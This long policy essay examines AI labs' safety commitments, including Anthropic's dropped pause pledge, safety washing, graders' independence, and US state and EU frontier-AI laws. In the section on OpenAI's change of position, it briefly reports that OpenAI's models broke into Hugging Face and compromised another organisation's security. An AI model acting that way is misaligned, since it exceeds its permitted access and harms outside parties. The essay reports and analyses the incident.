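Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog, describes how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also urge the American government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was firm. Williams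 and Freund say Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- **Its thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests in biology, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards as a precaution, but its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.
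- **The political climate was against regulation.** Anthropic had hoped to coordinate with governments by the time models became much more dangerous. Instead, policymakers gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **No company could provide the strongest safeguards alone.** The research organisation RAND has described a security standard, Level 5, for stopping the most capable state attackers. It considers the standard "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from national security agencies to meet it.

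These reasons don't all support dropping the pause commitment. If a company can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it could respond by being more careful. If it can't build the required safeguards, it can still stop, which is what a pause commitment is for. RAND's remark about impossibility was also about Level 5, but Anthropic stopped promising Level 4 as well, which is meant to protect model weights from theft by states.

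Competition is the strongest reason to abandon a costly commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

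Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company's risk assessments less honest, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and the company judges itself.

### What replaced it

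Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, but promised less about the future.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards, subject to the exception | Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
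| Protecting weights from theft by states | Required at a higher threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that can replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic had to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No longer a threshold; the remaining threshold for automated research is much higher |

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals on which it grades itself. It says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. One goal was to build an internal system for finding ways around its classifiers that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do this through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. A company can therefore meet a goal that doesn't bind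 it, but Anthropic chose this goal and judged the result, and nothing suggests that it had to hold back a product to succeed.

The policy also introduced the risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. In these reports Anthropic must acknowledge when it considers a model's risks significant, even if it thinks rivals' models would create much the same danger. If that comparison is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic could therefore announce that the industry is taking dangerous risks and release its own model without breaking its policy.

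Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies to a close race with a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

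Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it clarified that it might pause in other situations too, but it has not restored the old promise. The company's policy page, last updated on December 2, still lists the July version as current.

### How critics and defenders responded

Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy and now view it more favourably, but they still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have brought intense scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, and they don't expect the same response if Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk in a risk report. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because a company gives up something valuable when it stops.

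Critics also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent in return. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. Amodei later called for binding rules, in June and again in November, which partly answers this second criticism.

In their defence of the change, Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't keep.

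Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, acknowledges that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. Others argue that the old promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Williams and Freund were less troubled by its loss than some critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, the promise had given the public little protection, and its loss in February 2026 made less difference than it seemed to.

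Their comparison also leaves out an intermediate option. Anthropic could have replaced the pause commitment with smaller promises that it could keep whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund themselves suggest minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

### Weaker wording at other companies

Other companies had softened their promises earlier, sometimes by changing a single word. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI wrote that it would temporarily shut down a system if running it would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. In the final version that August, it wrote that it "may" do so. The draft was meant for future models that xAI had not yet started developing, so the company weakened the promise before it applied to any model.

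Google DeepMind made a similar change. In its first framework, in May 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take additional steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without those safeguards. In version 2.0, in February 2025, it wrote that its response "may involve" pausing deployment or development. Continuing without a pause would have broken the first commitment unless the company took those additional steps, but it would hardly break the second.

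Competitor clauses weaken promises in another way, by stating in advance when they stop applying. They vary in how much they demand of a company that uses them:

- **OpenAI** may reduce its required safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.
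- **Google DeepMind** wrote in version 2.0 that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. It set no comparable conditions.
- **Meta**, in its 2025 framework, asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta's isn't unique, so the threshold may never be reached.

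There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can download a dangerous model from one company, a second company may protect very few people by withholding a similar one. But several models can be more dangerous than one, because an attacker who can't get past one company's safeguards can try another's. The clauses also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's clause limits this by requiring it to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but if the rival is very careless, weak safeguards could still meet that requirement.

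### A simple model of broken promises

A company that cares only about money will break a promise if keeping it costs more than the penalty it expects for breaking it. If *C* is the cost of keeping the promise, *p* the chance that outsiders detect a breach, and *L* the value of the reputation it would then lose, the company breaks the promise when

*C* > *p* × *L*

Suppose keeping a promise would cause a delay that costs a company $1.5 billion. Breaking it would cost $1 billion in lost customers, recruits and goodwill if outsiders noticed, and there is an 80% chance they would. The expected penalty is $0.8 billion, less than the cost of the delay, so the company breaks its promise. These figures and those in the table are invented, but they help show which changes would matter.

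| Situation | Cost of keeping the promise | Chance of detection | Reputational loss | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.5 billion | 80% | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | Breaks it |
| Outsiders see everything | $1.5 billion | 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion | Breaks it |
| Rivals weaken their promises too | $1.5 billion | 80% | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | Breaks it |
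| Rivals delay as well | $0.5 billion | 80% | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | Keeps it |

Better audits alone can't make this promise worth keeping, because even if detection were certain, the penalty would be $0.5 billion too small to deter a violation. If the chance of detection were 80%, the reputational loss would have to be at least $1.875 billion. A legal fine could make up the difference if it were large enough and likely enough to be imposed.

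Each company that weakens its promises reduces the reputational loss for the next one that does so, because reputation is partly a comparison. An engineer who leaves a company over a broken promise needs a more careful company to join, and a customer needs another supplier. Amodei (2026) describes the reverse effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Recruits could not send that message if they had no better company to join.

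How much a company loses by delaying also depends on its rivals. A company that waits alone may lose its lead, but it loses much less if everyone waits. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry's position this way. In the last row of the table, the company cares no more about safety than before, but it keeps its promise because its rivals have stopped too.

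A company can also revise its promise openly instead of breaking it. Everyone will notice, but the company may lose less respect because it has been honest and has not yet done anything dangerous. If an open revision would cost the company in the example $0.3 billion in reputation, it would be better off revising the promise than keeping or breaking it. Open revision fits Anthropic's behaviour better than a simple breach does. Anthropic kept its promise to add protections against biological misuse, which it says it could do at reasonable cost, and revised the promises it expected to be much more expensive.

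The model leaves out conscience. Executives may want to avoid a catastrophe whether or not anyone would blame them. The model also treats the cost of keeping a promise as fixed, although a promise can reduce that cost by making a company prepare. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and a company that has its safeguards ready doesn't need to delay.

### Did Anthropic's grades fall?

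After Anthropic dropped the pledge, its grades in the Future of Life Institute's index barely fell. Its overall grade was C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, and its score fell by only 0.01. Its grade for safety frameworks rose to a B-, although the experts had the new policy available to review. This suggests that graders are not a large part of the reputational penalty.

The experts may have thought that the risk reports and the Roadmap more than made up for the lost promise. That would have been a defensible judgment, since Williams and Freund also saw value in both. Changes in the panel could also have affected the grade. The grade therefore doesn't show that the experts ignored the lost promise, but it also doesn't show a penalty that would discourage other companies from dropping theirs.

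Averaging grades across six domains would also have softened any penalty. Lowering Anthropic's framework grade by a full letter would have reduced its overall score by only about 0.17, to 2.49, and it would still have had a C+ and ranked first. To penalize a company clearly for dropping its most important promise, the institute would have to report the change separately or cap the company's overall grade.

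Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, which the index doesn't measure. Nobody has shown how many recruits or customers the company lost as a result.

### The delay of November 2026

The best evidence against a purely financial model came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

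Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

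So a company without a binding pause commitment still slowed down, at some disadvantage to itself. However, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates from its model that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

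Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different effects of the delay. Six weeks may matter a great deal to Anthropic's market position while barely changing the date at which AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic can also use the time for other research, so the delay would hurt it less than six weeks of doing nothing. Without an estimate of how much the delay hurt Anthropic, nobody can say how severely it tested the company's willingness to make sacrifices.

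The 14-day wait could have a larger effect. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the wait hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

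Outsiders also can't easily tell what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the deception. The METR staff who work inside Anthropic might be able to answer the question if the company let them examine its training plans and publish what they found.

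OpenAI, like Anthropic, has stopped temporarily. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in forced it to pause model training, Axios reports. Anthropic's delay is more impressive because Amodei describes it as a precaution, whereas OpenAI's pause followed a serious failure. But both companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

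Amodei does not present the delay as a reason to rely on companies' goodwill. In the same essay, he proposes legislation with mandatory testing and limits on how quickly companies can use new models to improve the next ones, and he describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following those rules voluntarily. He still rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

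### Is an open revision scrutiny at work?

Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that its policy change shows scrutiny working. The company explained its reasons and kept the old versions online, so critics could compare the texts and see exactly what it had removed. A company that quietly replaced "would" with "may" would have deserved much less credit. Frameworks also need to change as people learn more, and if the public punished every revision severely, companies would promise less or keep bad rules.

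A pause commitment is supposed to reassure people that a company will pause even when it has strong reasons not to. If the company can withdraw the commitment as that time approaches, people learn only what the company currently intends. In February 2026, critics understood what Anthropic was doing and objected publicly, but the new policy took effect anyway. Scrutiny produced a good explanation and a clear record, but it didn't preserve the commitment.

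Anthropic's rules for changing its policy make it easy to drop a commitment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it can announce that it is dropping a promise on the day the promise ends. It could instead commit to giving several months' notice before it weakens the policy, and require the trust's consent. Employees, customers and legislators would then have time to respond while the old promise still applied. Anthropic could still drop the notice period, but doing so without the promised notice would break its commitment.

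## Can scrutiny serve a company's reputation rather than safety?

Scrutiny can make a company look safer than it is, and at least one AI company has cited voluntary safety measures to argue for lighter legal duties. Published safety grades have probably misled fewer people, because most are too low for companies to advertise.

### What counts as safety washing

Safety washing means presenting a company as safer than its conduct warrants. Alaga and colleagues use the term for companies that claim their frameworks are better than they are, but a company can also do it with its research, its leaders' speeches or its grades. It can give a false impression without lying, for example by publishing only the tests its model passed.

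An honest failure can look like safety washing from outside. The two differ in whether the company knew its claim was misleading and in what it did once it found out. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters would be safety washing if the people who advertised the filters had known about it. The company chose to disclose the gap, which suggests an honest failure. Ordinary publicity differs from both because a company that promotes a working safeguard leaves people with an accurate impression.

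Anthropic's old pause commitment is a harder case. The company published the exception for careless rivals, but according to Williams and Freund, it let readers overlook it and got credit for a stronger promise than it had made.

Outsiders can rarely see a company's motives, so a test has to rely on things they can observe.

| How reputation could benefit more than safety | What outsiders would see | Evidence in AI so far |
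|---|---|---|
| Companies improve the text that graders read | Documents get better while tests of actual safeguards don't | A gap between words and conduct, but no proof that grading caused it |
| People call the best of a weak field safe | Companies advertise their rank and leave out the grade | Plausible, with little evidence |
| Companies use voluntary schemes to ward off law | Companies cite their promises as a reason for lighter legal duties | Documented |
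| Graders depend on the companies they grade | Graders with money or access at stake give higher marks than others | Ties documented, but no sign of softer grades |

### Better documents, same practice

Graders reward good documents partly because documents are the evidence available to them. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that some of the companies' fuller frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

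Speeches take even less effort than documents, and the institute also considers how openly a company's leaders discuss catastrophe. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, warned jurors in a 2026 trial that AI "could kill us all", while reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, and the institute notes that his warnings became sharper as Anthropic weakened its commitments. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries stopped at once on verifiable terms, so the endorsements require no action until rivals agree.

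The institute concluded that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. This doesn't show that grading made companies neglect their safeguards, since they had reasons to sound responsible before anyone graded them. Better evidence would be a company moving staff from working on a safeguard to writing a document to raise its grade. Reviewers also gave xAI an F despite Musk's warnings.

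### First place in a weak field

Two headlines about the 2026 index show how a ranking can mislead. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East announced that Anthropic had topped the index, while eWeek reported that no major lab had scored above a C+. Both headlines were correct, but readers would learn only from eWeek's that the top-ranked company had done badly. The institute itself listed the ranking first among its key findings.

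A ranking can help a customer choose between AI companies, but a legislator deciding whether to regulate them needs to know whether any is good enough, which a ranking doesn't show. Graders could reduce the confusion by publishing their results alongside the grade they would consider adequate. A company would mislead customers or officials if it told them that first place means its models are safe. None of the sources cited above reports a company doing this.

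### Why companies regulate themselves to avoid law

Companies may restrain themselves because they expect legislators to restrain them if they don't. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that political action takes effort, so campaigning for a law may no longer be worthwhile if companies give people part of what they want in advance. They tested this with data on toxic releases and found that companies cut their releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

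An example with invented numbers shows when this hurts the public. Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign costing 40 would certainly get it passed. People campaign only if they think the law would add more than 40.

| Situation | Real value of voluntary safeguards | Value the public believes | Cost of a campaign | Does the public campaign? | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
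| No self-regulation | 0 | 0 | 40 | Yes | 60 |
| Genuine self-regulation | 61 | 61 | 40 | No | 61 |
| Safety washing | 20 | 61 | 40 | No | 20 |
| Campaigning becomes harder | 21 | 21 | 80 | No | 21 |

Genuine self-regulation leaves the public slightly better off than a law would, because nobody has to pay for a campaign. Safety washing leaves the public 40 worse off, since people who knew the truth would have campaigned and gained 60. An honest grader could prevent this by telling the public what the safeguards are worth. In the last row, nobody is deceived, but companies can offer much less because their opponents face higher costs.

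Dana and Nadler argue in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that the benefits of self-regulation depend on the initiative being genuine, and may be smaller than those of government regulation. Egorov and Harstad (2017) find in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

People may also be easier to satisfy than the simple model assumes. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked voters, activists and officials how strongly they supported strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They asked again after describing voluntary promises companies might make, such as using packaging with 70% or 30% recycled content, with either all or half of companies taking part.

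Malhotra (2019) reports that supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of simulated cases when companies did nothing, but in only 16% when the whole industry adopted a weak standard and 4% when it adopted a demanding one. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they did. These experiments weren't about AI, but they suggest that a vague pledge signed by every leading developer could weaken support for regulation more than a strict policy at one company.

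### What AI companies have said about laws

The main American test cases are SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 of 2026. The Future of Life Institute recorded these positions:

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed |
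| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | An industry group representing it opposed | A trade association it belongs to opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | A trade association it belongs to opposed |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance |

Opposing a bill doesn't by itself show that a company is using voluntary promises to avoid law, because the company may think the bill is a bad one. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 and said it supported federal regulation instead. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Congress did not pass an equivalent law. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener said in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and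 rarely work out well for the public".

A letter that OpenAI sent to Newsom in August 2025 is better evidence. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He argued that federal agencies have security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacks. That is a reasonable argument for federal testing, but OpenAI had entered its own federal testing arrangement voluntarily, and the proposal could have allowed such an arrangement to satisfy a state's legal requirements. California passed SB 53 the following month, though *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*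 (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying had weakened it.

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited lawsuits against AI companies over catastrophic harm. It would have protected companies that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). A company that had been careless but not reckless could therefore have used its reports as part of its defence. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was very weak and unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill that included incident reporting and liability for some harms to children. Both companies later endorsed SB 315.

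People in the industry have also spent heavily on elections. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, which the Future of Life Institute says has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025. Leading the Future campaigns against "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release, and had spent almost $16 million by May 2026. Lehane says OpenAI doesn't directly fund such groups. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI guardrails and plans to back 30 to 50 candidates. In the example above, spending against regulation raises the cost of campaigning for a law, and spending in support of regulation lowers it.

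### OpenAI's change of position

In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the break-in had not triggered the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

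Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, went further in September and called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments. Lehane also endorsed four more California bills, acknowledging that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them. Lehane was less forthcoming about SB 53, writing that OpenAI "has supported" it, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025.

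The theory that companies act to forestall law doesn't easily explain why one would ask for a stronger law. OpenAI may have learned from the break-in or wanted to repair its reputation. It may also have wanted its rivals to bear the same costs. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and an expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might struggle to absorb such costs. However, SB 53 requires frameworks only from companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. If the new duties had the same revenue threshold, they would burden OpenAI's large rivals and spare most start-ups.

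Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, accuses large companies of exaggerating existential risk to win rules that lock out smaller competitors. Mistral has a commercial interest in making that claim, as OpenAI does in asking for rules it can already meet. These interests don't determine whether a particular rule would make people safer.

### How independent are the graders?

Graders and AI companies have many ties. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices by invitation, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework before ranking it third. People also move between the organisations that write rules, assess companies and build models, as three contributors to the Carnegie paper on California's approach have done. David Krueger, who reviews companies for the Future of Life Institute's index, was a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute. Another reviewer, Robert Trager, has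 a post at GovAI, which published the grading rubric.

These ties could make graders more lenient, but the evidence doesn't show that they have. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate while relying on the company for access. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, but its reviewers gave his company a failing grade in 2026. Graders with no inside access to Anthropic's models ranked the company first, so access can't explain its rank, although shared friends and assumptions might.

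The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and in its 2026 survey it asked companies about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators. Such disclosure can reveal payments and board seats, but not a researcher's hope of working for one of the companies next year.

Graders' political aims could bias them in the other direction. The index gives companies credit for supporting the institute's own October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. In the same domain, only companies that advocate stronger safety standards "publicly and legislatively" can earn an A. Sneha Revanur, another reviewer, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. People who want a law have a reason to find voluntary measures inadequate, and a company that opposes a bad bill could lose marks for it.

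The direct effect on the overall grade is probably small. If reviewers weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, the statement and policy indicators would together make up a fifth of that domain's score and a thirtieth of the overall score. Going from full marks to none on both would lower a company's overall score by at most about 0.14 points. That could move a company across a grade boundary, but it is much smaller than Anthropic's 2.01-point lead over xAI.

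### Do poor grades answer the charge?

Defenders of grading can point out that the Future of Life Institute's index gave failing grades to a third of the companies, which a scheme meant to improve their reputations would be unlikely to do. The institute also told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their public-policy positions into line with their safety commitments, and told OpenAI to make its thresholds "externally enforceable". Critics could easily use these results to embarrass a company that cited the index as proof that it needed no regulation.

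Companies' public promises can also help people who want binding regulation. Supporters of SB 1047 argued that it mostly required what AI companies had already promised to the White House and at the Seoul summit. A company could still object to the bill's penalties or wording, but it could hardly call the basic practices unreasonable. The governor still vetoed the bill, but its supporters would have found this argument harder to make if the companies had promised nothing.

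It is less clear whether poor grades can undo the political effect of a weak scheme. Malhotra and colleagues told people how little the companies would do, and a weak standard still reduced support for regulation when the whole industry adopted it. But a non-expert can't judge from a figure such as 30% recycled content whether a standard is adequate, while an F makes it clear that the standard is not. Repeating the experiment with grades attached would show whether they restore support for regulation.

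## What does binding law add, and how much of it rests on the same frameworks?

Binding law adds fines, deadlines and duties, and it applies even to companies that would rather publish nothing. But in California, New York and Illinois, a company still writes most of the safety rules it must follow, so the law is rarely much stricter than the company's own framework. The European Union's AI Act is stricter because it includes duties that a company can't rewrite and lets officials examine a model and restrict its sale.

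### Rules that a company writes and the state enforces

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A company writes rules for its own business, which it understands better than officials do. A public agency approves the rules, or sends them back if they are too weak. The company employs its own inspectors, who must tell the agency if managers overrule them, and the agency checks the inspectors' work. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that companies would be tempted to write rules that let them evade the spirit of the law. The main protection against this is that the agency must approve the rules.

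The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not require any official to approve a company's framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. A company that skipped a subject would break the law, but it would probably comply if it covered all ten with weak rules.

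The law doesn't create inspectors either. It bars retaliation against employees who report a violation, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The law doesn't require anyone inside the company to tell the state when managers overrule a safety decision.

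*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws. It argues that lawmakers were right to start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Three states with almost the same law

The state laws rely on frameworks partly because stricter bills failed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules for frontier AI, including six state bills. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

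| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | More than 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission |
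| Who needs a framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Signatories of the Code of Practice, whatever their revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year | No, though the Code asks for outside evaluation in many cases |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
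| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This threshold is much lower than those in OpenAI's framework and the GovAI rubric. The states also require a developer to report its risk assessments when it releases a model, and forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

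The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that frameworks were already normal practice among the main developers. It wanted a law because not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Because of the law's revenue threshold, a company with a dangerous model and $400 million in revenue still needs no framework. The legislature noted that smaller companies might one day require another law.

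New York's original bill was stricter than California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the similarities between the two laws more important than their remaining differences.

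As in California, large developers in New York must implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's amended law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules as well as enforce them. If the department used that authority to specify how precise a framework has to be, New York would come closer to the system Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

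Illinois, whose governor signed its law on July 6, 2026, is the only one of the three to require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference. The details below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature. Each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor and provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

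Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The bill entitles state officials only to the redacted report, so an auditor could see important evidence that the Attorney General, who has to decide whether to sue, would not.

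Like Anthropic's yearly compliance review, the audit is mainly about procedure. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards.

### What the European Union adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how a company can meet these duties. Companies that follow its safety and security chapter write a framework much like the voluntary ones, with risk tiers, safeguards and criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

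Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so. The Act's biggest advantage over the state laws is that a company in the European market has to reduce systemic risks whatever its framework contains. A Californian company that deletes a promise from its framework, by contrast, no longer has a legal duty to keep it.

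Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

European law is broader too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* compares its threshold of 10²⁵ operations with the American one, which is ten times higher. CSIS adds that the Commission can designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk, and that the EU's list of harms includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A broad law isn't necessarily better at preventing catastrophes, because officials who must also watch for manipulation and environmental harm have less time for the risk of biological weapons.

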